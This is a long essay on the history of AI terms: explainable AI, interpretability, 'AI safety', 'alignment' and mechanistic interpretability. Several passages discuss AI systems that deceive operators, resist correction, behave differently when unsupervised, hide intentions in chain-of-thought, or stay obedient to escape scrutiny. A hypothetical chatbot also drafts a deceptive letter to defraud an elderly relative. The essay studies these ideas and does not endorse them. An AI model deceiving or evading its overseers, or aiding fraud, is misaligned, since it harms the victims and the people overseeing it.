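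The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis is how researchers responded to negative results. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some popular explanation methods can, in certain cases, do no better than random guessing at identifying what influences a model. Berkouk and colleagues see little effect on practice in the field. In research on algorithmic fairness, by contrast, proofs that certain goals are incompatible changed how people posed the problem. Researchers who answer mainly to outside demand might well ignore such results. But explainability researchers might also keep using these methods because they have no better ones, and the proofs are too recent for a slow reaction to mean much.

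A second 2024 abstract, Berkouk's *Heterogeneity without controversy*, makes the stronger claim that controversy over explainable AI is almost non-existent. The disputes over Zachary Lipton's and Cynthia Rudin's arguments, described below, make that difficult to accept. The 2025 article is more careful and acknowledges critics both inside and outside the field.

Confirming the shield hypothesis would require evidence that explanations deflected criticism, such as a regulator dropping a demand, or a hospital overruling its doctors' objections to a model because it came with explanations. Author counts cannot show this. Berkouk's 2022 slides cite an IBM survey in which 90 percent of companies that used neural networks considered it critical to be able to explain a decision. This supports the claim that businesses want explanations, though IBM sells AI to businesses and the survey does not show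 how they use the explanations.

### Deep learning and European law as rival causes

The field could also have grown for reasons largely unrelated to DARPA. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, trace the revival of the problem to the image-recognition contest that Hinton's group won in 2012. Earlier contestants had chosen which features of an image their programs should measure, so they could say what the programs were doing. Hinton's network had 60 million adjustable numbers and found its own features. As companies and governments adopted such networks, more people needed to understand them.

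European law added to the demand for explanations. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call. In certain situations it entitles people to information about the logic behind an automated decision, and by 2017 researchers were citing it as a major reason to work on explanations. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but it came too late to account for the change in vocabulary.

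The boom in deep learning explains why more researchers wanted to understand models, but not why they adopted a new term when "interpretability" had served them well enough. The GDPR could better explain the change, since its preamble mentions a right to an explanation and academics were already debating what that meant in the summer of 2016. However, neither "explainable AI" nor "XAI" appears in the regulation, and both were in the title of DARPA's programme. Deep learning and the law probably created most of the demand for this research, while DARPA popularised the name researchers used for it. No one has shown that researchers would have written fewer papers or won fewer grants if Gunning had called the programme "interpretable AI".

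### Lipton on the many meanings of "interpretability"

The older term, "interpretable", had already drawn criticism for being vague before DARPA chose "explainable" instead. In June 2016 Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, circulated *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some wanted a model they could trust, while others wanted to learn about causes in the world, check that a decision was fair, or know whether the model would work in new conditions. A model that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

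Lipton also distinguished the properties that people had in mind. A model is transparent in one sense if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, in a second if each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and in a third if people understand how its learning method behaves. Other researchers wanted an explanation after the fact, or "post hoc", instead. This could be a sentence, a picture or a similar example that tells the user something useful without revealing how the model works.

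These distinctions undermined the common assumption that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable and that neural networks are not. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs in their head, and the weights mean little if researchers have built those inputs from obscure combinations of the raw data. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense. He also warned that a method designed to produce satisfying explanations may produce misleading ones.

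*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, defines interpretability broadly, as roughly the ability to present something to a person in understandable terms, but calls for precise testing. Researchers could test an explanation on experts doing their real work or on ordinary people doing a simplified task, or they could measure a stand-in such as the size of a decision tree. A vague word does little harm if every claim comes with such a test. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on researchers agreeing on the tests, which they have not yet done.

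### Rudin against explaining black boxes

In 2019 Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should rely on interpretable models for such decisions. She used "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and "explainable" for black boxes that need a second model to explain them.

Rudin's first argument is that the second model, built to explain the black box, must be wrong about some cases. If it always agreed with the black box and worked in the same way, nobody would need the black box. Even when the two models agree, they may use different information. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had approximated its scores with a simple model that used race. Rudin replied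 that this did not prove COMPAS itself relied on race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which the program may have used instead.

Rudin also rejected the reason for accepting black boxes, which was that more accurate models are harder to explain. Gunning had shown applicants a chart on which the methods that predict best, such as deep learning, are the hardest to explain, and decision trees are the easiest to explain but the least accurate. The chart was not based on data, and Rudin reproduced it as a fiction. She argued that a simple model can usually predict about as well as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

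In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran an "explainable machine learning" challenge that asked entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. By the team's own account, it was about as accurate as the black boxes, and FICO gave it a special award. This suggests that work outside the organisers' idea of "explainable" could still be noticed, although one dataset and the team's own account are thin evidence.

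Gunning and Aha took the opposite view, that performance and explainability are inherently in tension. Their view is easiest to defend for images, sound and free text, where deep learning has a large lead and a short list of rules would perform very badly. The philosopher Will Fleisher answered Rudin's argument about accuracy in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models they know to be partly false, so an imperfect model of a black box can also give real understanding. This works well for an engineer who knows what the explanation leaves out, but it is less reassuring for a defendant who cannot find out, which is the kind of case Rudin had in mind.

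The dispute is about which models courts and hospitals should use, so it would matter whatever the terms, but it also moved the boundary of explainable AI. DARPA's 2016 call had cited a rule-based method for predicting strokes, which Rudin helped to develop, as an example of the interpretable models it might fund. Rudin's definition made this work an alternative to explainable AI, although DARPA's had included it.

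### Interchangeable words and proposals for new ones

Many people who work on explanation methods have not adopted Rudin's distinction. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who apply or study explanation methods for language models, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven of the 15 said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. When asked for definitions, though, ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. Usage varied more among the academics than among the people from industry.

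The sample is small, and only 14 of the 94 people the researchers approached were interested in taking part (the fifteenth came through a referral), so the proportion could easily differ elsewhere. Still, the interviews suggest that the choice of word was not the participants' main problem. Eleven of the 15 were dissatisfied with the methods they used, and several complained that there was no standard way to tell whether an explanation was good.

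In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) proposed abandoning the name. The 49 researchers, who include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and many universities, argue that explainable AI rests on paradoxes and false assumptions, and that further reform might only add to the confusion. Part of their evidence is the psychologist Robert Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems published from 2019 to 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, and few let users explore and adjust the explanation, the approach that helped people most.

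In place of explainable AI, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify a system's outputs, much as they would test any other product. They also call for firmer scientific foundations, systems designed for particular groups of users, and technical study of models without claiming to explain the world outside them. They accuse some defenders of the old field of using loose terms to "remain strategically flexible when confronting critical evaluations". Gieryn saw the same flexibility in Tyndall, who described science differently to the clergy and to the engineers.

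Their definition also suits their argument. They limit explainable AI to explanations added to a black box afterwards, which leaves out the interpretable models in DARPA's call, and they attribute the focus on users' trust to DARPA. They add that if an explanation matched a black box completely, the black box would count as an interpretable model and need no explainable AI. Under this definition, no explanation in the field can be known to be completely faithful, whatever researchers achieve. Hoffman's analysis is better evidence, because the systems it examined could have turned out to be useful. Since the group would keep the technical study of models, some existing work could continue under a new name.

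Amir-Hossein Karimi, one of the 49, also wrote his own paper, the one that counts the field's surveys. In it he keeps the name and proposes to rebuild the field on causality. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan and the person asks what would have changed the decision. A common approach is to raise the applicant's income in the data until the model approves the loan. But a higher income would probably also change the applicant's savings and debts, so the answer may be wrong. A correct answer requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and outside factors. One can then change the income, recalculate everything that depends on it and check whether the bank's model approves the loan.

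Karimi argues that people disagree about explanations because they have neglected this kind of model, and he offers proofs that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering the field's main questions. Sufficiency follows almost immediately from his definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. He acknowledges that the hard part is finding that model. Using causal models was not new to the field either, since the Charles River team had built them for neural networks under a four-year DARPA contract awarded in 2017.

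Other researchers are still trying to settle the vocabulary. In *GFGE* (October 2026), Zhong found three positions in the literature. Some writers hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, others that any explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse, and others use the words as synonyms. Zhong proposed defining interpretation as making sense of something for oneself and explanation as conveying that sense to someone else. This definition of explanation is close to the reason Gunning and Aha gave for choosing "explainable", which was that DARPA wanted systems that could convey their reasons to a user.

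## AI safety and alignment as they spread to industry, 2015 to 2026

DARPA named "explainable AI" from outside the field. By contrast, a small community that feared advanced AI could wipe out humanity promoted the names "AI safety" and "alignment", partly so that other people would take the fear seriously. Both names then spread to people who did not share that fear.

### Replacing "Friendly AI"

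Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how to design an AI that would be benevolent, or "Friendly". Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By 2014 MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wanted another name. He wrote in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014) that the term sounded whimsical and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the polite robot from *Star Wars*. He judged the alternatives largely by how outsiders would react:

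- "Safe AGI" would appeal to governments, which like to announce that they are funding public safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) But AI researchers might dismiss the goal as impossible.
- "AGI control" sounded more achievable, but might offend people who believed that sentient robots would have rights.
- "Ethical AGI" sounded like philosophy, which many people consider unproductive, and "beneficial AGI" sounded like the work of cranks with no mathematics.

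Muehlhauser disliked the term "AGI safety" least. Yudkowsky objected that most of MIRI's supporters were technology enthusiasts and associated "safety" with campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified food. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI's main difficulty was attracting brilliant researchers, and that funding would be easier to find once it had them. A commenter who talked to parts of the British government about AI said he could never use the term "friendly AI" there.

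The exchange is better evidence of motive than McCarthy's recollections of 1955, because the participants wrote down their reasons while they were choosing a name. It doesn't show whether a new name attracted any researchers or donors.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the name "the control problem" for the question of how people could control a system smarter than themselves. MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disliked the phrase and began to write about "alignment" instead. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that Russell suggested the word. Russell has said he did not coin it. According to Bensinger, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

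MIRI released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would tend to compete with people for resources and would have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction. They also argued that seeming to work in tests would not be enough, because people also needed a theory of why they could trust the system elsewhere.

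Bensinger explained that MIRI wanted to avoid names that made it seem to think of AI as a person, hate technology or practise moral philosophy. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, distancing MIRI from three groups with little standing among engineers.

### A wider "safety" and a narrower "alignment"

Researchers were already using the term "AI safety" when Muehlhauser wrote his post, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did the most to spread it. In the paper, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley discussed accidents that could result from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster. They wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Researchers who thought talk of extinction was absurd could therefore still work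 on preventing them.

David Krueger, a computer scientist in the community worried about extinction, describes the widening as deliberate. In his view, people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to legitimise their work by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing (Krueger 2026, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*). Muehlhauser's post supports this, since he had weighed "safety" for its appeal to outsiders. But Amodei and his colleagues also had a scientific reason to start with small accidents, which people can study before anyone builds a superintelligence.

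Some people foresaw that the wider name would be diluted. In a forum discussion in about 2017, one participant warned that if money came into AI safety, computing departments would relabel their research to get it, as chemists had done with nanotechnology. Krueger gives a later example. He and Yarin Gal were the first two research directors at the British government's AI safety institute, and Gal used the label "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety".

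By then many people in Krueger's community preferred "alignment". The researcher davidad gave a timeline of the main steps in the forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name that July. Wikipedia's editors switched to the term in April 2020. OpenAI was advertising jobs on its alignment team, and DeepMind was publishing papers about alignment. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to the risk of extinction.

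### What Christiano meant by it

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" in 2017, after Bensinger suggested the term. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he explained that some people had been uneasy about the term "the control problem" and that the two terms also differed slightly in meaning. Controlling an AI could include locking it inside a secure computer in case its goals differed from its operator's, while aligning it meant avoiding that difference.

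On 7 April 2018, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it "is trying to do what" the operator wants. In his example, a human assistant goes out to buy apples, thinking the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because alignment concerns motives. Learning about the oranges would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since nobody knew how to apply words like "trying" to an AI system.

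Christiano sometimes used "alignment" more broadly. In his undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, he told applicants that "AI alignment" meant building systems that "robustly advance human interests". He limited the money to work that would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) and advance alignment more than AI in general. The definition affected who could get a grant, but so did the other conditions, and Christiano warned applicants that he would favour topics he considered important.

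Yudkowsky's definition was even broader. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, he described alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". In February 2023, Krueger complained on the Alignment Forum that people treated "alignment" and "existential safety" as synonyms, and that this made it seem that aligning AI was the only way to prevent extinction. He wanted to keep "alignment" for the narrower meaning of getting an AI to try to do what people want.

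Another participant replied that the broad meaning had come first and that Christiano had caused the confusion by narrowing it. Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky's page was older than he had thought, but he called its definition extremely bad. Nearly everyone in AI believes their work helps produce good outcomes, so under that definition nearly everyone works on alignment. In another discussion, he said that "alignment" had never simply meant that AI doesn't kill everyone, and that people who defined it so broadly should not complain when others did too.

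Krueger says that people popularised the term "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Andrew Critch and Krueger had published a research agenda for "human existential safety" in 2020. In the discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger thought "AGI existential safety" was the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms, but he still liked "alignment" for the technical work.

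The community never settled on one vocabulary. A post titled *Branding* recommended "AGI safety", arguing that people nod and smile at "safety" but that "alignment" means nothing to them. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposed splitting "alignment" into "aimability" (getting a system to do what its makers intend) and "goalcraft" (choosing good goals for it).

### How "alignment" became an engineering word

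In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. It could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) gives the example of translating the names of fruits into French. A user who typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and "Apple ->" could expect GPT-3 to answer "Pomme". The model could translate, but the user had to find a pattern that would get it to do so.

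Engineers dealt with this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write examples of good answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. It then produces several answers to the same request, which people rank. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues had developed an early version of this method in 2017 and saw it as a step towards aligning advanced AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind paper by Leike, Krueger and others, defined the alignment problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Christiano's definition was about what a system is trying to do. The DeepMind definition was easier to use because it was about behaviour, which engineers can measure.

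OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) quotes the InstructGPT paper as an example of how the meaning of "alignment" shifted. The InstructGPT paper says that language models can be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and concludes that "these models are not aligned with their users". Under Christiano's definition, a model that gives a false answer because it lacks the facts may be perfectly aligned.

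The word "alignment" therefore reached industry together with a technique and its inventors, so its spread involved more than the kind of relabelling seen in nanotechnology. But engineers who had never worried about human extinction soon used the technique to improve products and also called that work alignment.

A model aligned in the engineers' sense may not be aligned in the earlier sense, because training rewards answers and cannot directly reward motives. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose only goal is a high score could give the same answers and so receive the same rewards. They might behave differently once the second model found another way to raise its score or was no longer supervised. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a theory of why a system could be trusted, and human feedback does not supply one.

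### One chatbot, judged three ways

Suppose a chatbot follows its users' instructions 99 times in 100. A man asks it to write to his elderly aunt and persuade her to lend him her savings for his café, without mentioning that the café is nearly bankrupt. The chatbot writes a warm and convincing letter.

Christiano was calling his definition "intent alignment" by the time of his 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. Under that definition, if the man is the chatbot's operator, the letter is some evidence that the chatbot is aligned. It isn't conclusive, because a system trying to earn a high rating might write the same letter as one trying to help him. The one failure in 100 isn't conclusive either, since the chatbot may have misunderstood.

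The man's intention is also unclear. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If the aunt loses her money and stops speaking to him, he may insist he never intended that. The paper recommends setting the target in advance, because people can otherwise reconstruct the intention to suit the result.

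Value alignment means that the chatbot acts in accordance with someone's values. Most people would say that it fails this test because it helped deceive the aunt. Refusing would pass, but it would fail intent alignment with the man. If the operator were instead the company that runs the chatbot, and the company had forbidden fraud, refusing would satisfy intent alignment too.

We learn little from the letter about takeover avoidance, Jha and colleagues' name for the original concern. In this sense, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. They have in mind future systems that pursue broad, long-term objectives and hide them until people can no longer interfere. A chatbot that pursues nothing beyond the conversation could write the fraudulent letter and still count as aligned by this definition. A far more capable system that followed every instruction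 for years because obedience kept its operators from looking closely would be misaligned, though both systems might score 99 out of 100.

Even the meaning of "intent alignment" has changed. In the 2023 dispute, Krueger wanted to reserve "alignment" for what an AI tries to do, but he now explains "intent alignment" as "the AI behaves as intended".

### Do the meanings compete?

The different meanings matter mainly when the same research does not serve all of them. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that this sometimes happens. Besides takeover avoidance, they distinguish "task reliability", which means doing what the developers want, and "social judiciousness", which means not creating or worsening harmful trends in society.

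Their main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. People who worry about misinformation want less of it, but people who worry about AI takeover may object to reducing it without other safeguards, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at deceiving its testers. In another example, developers train a model not to write anything objectionable in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This makes the text look better, but the model may learn to hide its intentions.

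The three meanings also require different evidence. Developers can check whether a model does a specified task, but nobody can list every unwanted thing it might do. A recommendation system that gets more clicks, as its makers intended, succeeds on task reliability even if it makes users addicted or more hostile to each other.

Jha and colleagues want conferences to create separate submission tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment research. They also warn that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the meanings of alignment. An official who wants to know whether a model could copy itself to other computers might therefore order an alignment audit and get a test for demographic bias, or the reverse.

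They accept that some projects serve more than one of the goals. Filtering training data, for example, may help against both takeover and social harm with little loss of a model's abilities. They answer the objection that the goals mostly agree in practice by saying that nobody has made a good case for this. But they have not measured how often the goals conflict, and they list as an open question whether reducing hallucination makes models better at scheming. They do show that progress under one meaning of alignment need not be progress under another, so an unqualified claim of "progress on alignment" is hard to interpret.

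### What researchers on language call alignment

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined how researchers use the word "alignment" in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched 37,260 English abstracts published from 2022 to 2025 in the field's main archive and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "value" and "feedback". They then used software to remove irrelevant topics such as medicine. Three people read the remaining 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers that focused on alignment. Of these, 281 dealt with text and with what they call sociotechnical alignment, meaning whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable.

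A program sorted the 281 papers into ten clusters by the words in their abstracts:

| Subject of the cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Bias, truthfulness and stereotypes | 45 |
| Human feedback and reward models | 39 |
| Preference data and ranking of answers | 36 |
| Attacks on safeguards and defences against them | 32 |
| Theories and datasets of values | 28 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Moral beliefs | 22 |
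| Alignment across languages | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency in dialogue | 17 |
| Cultural differences | 16 |

The three readers also recorded what each paper was trying to align a model to. Their most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not make the target clear. A full paper may be clearer than its abstract, but Dönmez and Falenska also read many of the papers closely and found the same vagueness about whose values counted and why. Researchers often called people's ratings of answers "human values" without justifying that description.

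None of the ten clusters is about takeover. This does not mean that language researchers ignore it, because Dönmez and Falenska selected papers on social desirability and left out 216 of the 497 that focused on alignment. Researchers also publish work on takeover elsewhere. The search keywords affected the result too, since "feedback" and "preferences" will find papers about training on human feedback. The map is good evidence that "alignment" covers work as different as resisting attacks and adapting to a user's tastes, but it is a poor guide to how much of each kind of work there is in AI as a whole.

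In *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), five IBM researchers call "alignment" an "empty signifier", a word with no underlying meaning that different parties have taken over for their own goals. They repeat a joke by Zachary Lipton, the critic of "interpretability", that the definition now covers the entire history of technology. But they then propose widening it to include a model's knowledge and skills as well as its behaviour. Christiano had excluded knowledge and skills when he distinguished what an assistant knows from what it is trying to do.

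### Reassurance or serious attention?

In his second post, Krueger warns that the word "alignment" makes AI seem safer than it is. When he hears that a model is "very aligned", he cannot tell whether the speaker has any way of knowing. He calls this "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be harder than alignment itself. He also objects to talk of "solving" alignment when every current model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is acceptable. He thinks even a solution would not be enough to prevent disaster, because a company could align its AI perfectly with the pursuit of profit, or a small group could use an obedient system to seize power. He notes that all the confusions he lists are falsely reassuring.

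Others think companies benefit from this. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) coins "glosslighting" for using a term that suggests one thing to the public and investors while keeping a narrow technical meaning to fall back on. On this account, "alignment" sounds like harmony with human values, but an engineer may mean only a score from a reward model. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic who says financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

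MIRI, Christiano and DeepMind were already using "alignment" in different ways by 2018, before AI companies had chatbots to sell, so the ambiguity did not begin as a corporate strategy. Companies can still benefit from it. A chatbot that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't, so a company can improve its product and report the same work as progress on alignment. Showing that a company exploits the ambiguity would require examples in which it used success at following instructions as evidence of alignment in the broader sense.

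Some people in industry are more careful. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures. One was how well they complied with a written specification of their behaviour. He added that the improvement was not keeping pace with the rising stakes. He called the graphs fake because they illustrated his intuitions. A year earlier, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he had described safety and alignment as AI capabilities themselves. This makes sense if alignment is something a model does well or badly, but it removes the line that Christiano drew between ability and motive. (Critics also accuse some researchers of safetywashing, which means presenting work that mainly improves capability as progress in safety.)

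The best evidence for the wider use comes from Krueger himself. He recalls that before GPT-3, most AI researchers were not thinking about alignment, and many considered it silly to speak of an AI's goals. Afterwards, he writes, the problems he and his colleagues had long worked on went from being dismissed to being central to the field "almost overnight". Companies recruited for alignment teams, and researchers with no connection to MIRI took up the subject. Muehlhauser had wanted a name that would help attract brilliant researchers, and "alignment" did this far better than "Friendly AI".

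It is unclear how much of this was due to the label. Krueger credits GPT-3, whose failure to follow instructions was a problem that any company would have paid people to fix, whatever it was called. The label may still have helped by leading some of those people to the older writing on AI takeover, but nobody has traced how many.

Krueger recalls a researcher recently telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier, because "alignment" then referred to the worry about extinction and "safety" was the respectable term. This is a single remark, recalled by someone who has long campaigned for clearer terms, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is. But a count of people working on "alignment" would include this researcher, and so would overstate how many are working on the problem that MIRI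 described in 2014.

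## Mechanistic interpretability and the question of who belongs, 2020 to 2024

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" because he wanted sceptical colleagues to take a new kind of research seriously. He meant the name to mark a difference in method. By 2024, many people used it for the work of a particular community. Researchers from an older community, which had studied the insides of language models since 2016, were asking what made some research "mechanistic" and some not.

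### Saliency maps, circuits, probes and patching

The units of a neural network are also called neurons, and the value a neuron passes on is its activation. Researchers have several ways of studying what happens between a network's input and output.

To make a saliency map of a photograph that a network has labelled "dog", researchers typically calculate how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlight the most influential pixels. The map may show that the ears mattered, but not how the network used them to arrive at the label.

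A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together perform a recognisable step. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that switches on when earlier neurons detect windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read this rule for finding cars from the weights.

A probe is a much simpler model that researchers train on a network's activations. To test whether a language model encodes that the subject of a sentence is plural, they record its activations on many sentences and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A linear probe does this using only a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the language model may not use it. Success can also mislead, since some early probes seemed to extract more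 from random numbers than from the activations of trained models.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which left out the model-editing paper, illustrates it with the phrases "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers record the model's activations on the Eiffel Tower phrase, then run the model on the Colosseum phrase with one activation replaced by its recorded value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation helped to carry information about the landmark's location. Repeating this for many activations shows which parts of the model matter.

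### A name for sceptics

In two 2024 posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah explained why he wanted a new name. Shortly before he left Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted people like this to see that his work was different and to give it a second look. At OpenAI, where he started an interpretability team, he used the new name for the goal of working out how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

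Others shared the colleague's doubts about saliency, which was the main approach to interpretability in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers from 2016 to 2020 that contributed to these doubts. Vision also dominated machine learning. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the leading language conferences. Olah's distinction between circuits and saliency maps therefore set circuits apart from most of the interpretability research his colleagues knew.

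Like Tyndall, Olah stressed a contrast with a rival to get a hearing, though his rival was another method in his own field. He explained his reasons up to six years later, after the name had succeeded, but documents from 2020 support his account. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers worried about not being taken seriously. They argued that claims about circuits are "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The paper uses the word "mechanistic" only in a closing note on contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to 2018.

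In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, written for an audience of vision researchers, Olah (2020) distinguished his work more sharply from other interpretability research. He asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network, and added that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". His team had studied about 10,000 neurons in one image-recognition network and thought they understood about 3,000 of them quite well. When they removed a detector for heads facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. They also set the weights of hundreds of neurons by hand, using a small program, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the ones the network had learned.

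The new name therefore marked a real difference in method in computer vision. Olah was also building a community around it. In his slides, he advertised an online chat channel with more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and said that about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits.

### The move to language

Olah and several colleagues then left OpenAI for Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from images to language models. Their first report there, published that December, contained the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability (MI), as the attempt to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In March 2022 they published a second report, on induction heads, the components that let a model continue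 a repeated pattern such as "ABABA".

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying how language models worked internally. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in November 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops in the field. In July 2020, four months after *Zoom In*, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own conference track. By then NLP researchers had trained probes, traced which words a model draws on when it processes another word, and linked single neurons to sentiment or grammar. They had often checked their results by intervening in the model.

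Olah's contrast between MI and saliency maps meant little in NLP because researchers there had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that MI's approach was "crucial and novel" in vision, but that its goals and methods in language continued existing work. MI researchers later adopted gradient-based methods related to saliency maps, which removed even the original contrast.

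### Four definitions and a stricter one

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- The narrow technical definition covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how an input leads to an output.
- The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural definition covers any research by the MI community.
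- The broad cultural definition covers all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

Under the cultural definitions, a paper belongs to the MI community if its lead authors entered the field through MI or the associated alignment community, and to the NLP community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at the ACL.

Some researchers who study causation in neural networks want a stricter technical definition of mechanistic interpretability (MI) that requires an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early MI research and that few people have adopted it.

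The table below applies all five definitions to four examples. Behavioural testing means changing a model's inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is a method for finding where a language model stores a fact and changing that fact.

| Work | Complete causal path | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
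|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Anthropic) | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe (by NLP researchers) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Behavioural testing (by NLP researchers) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ROME | No | Yes | Yes | No, according to Nanda's guide | Yes |

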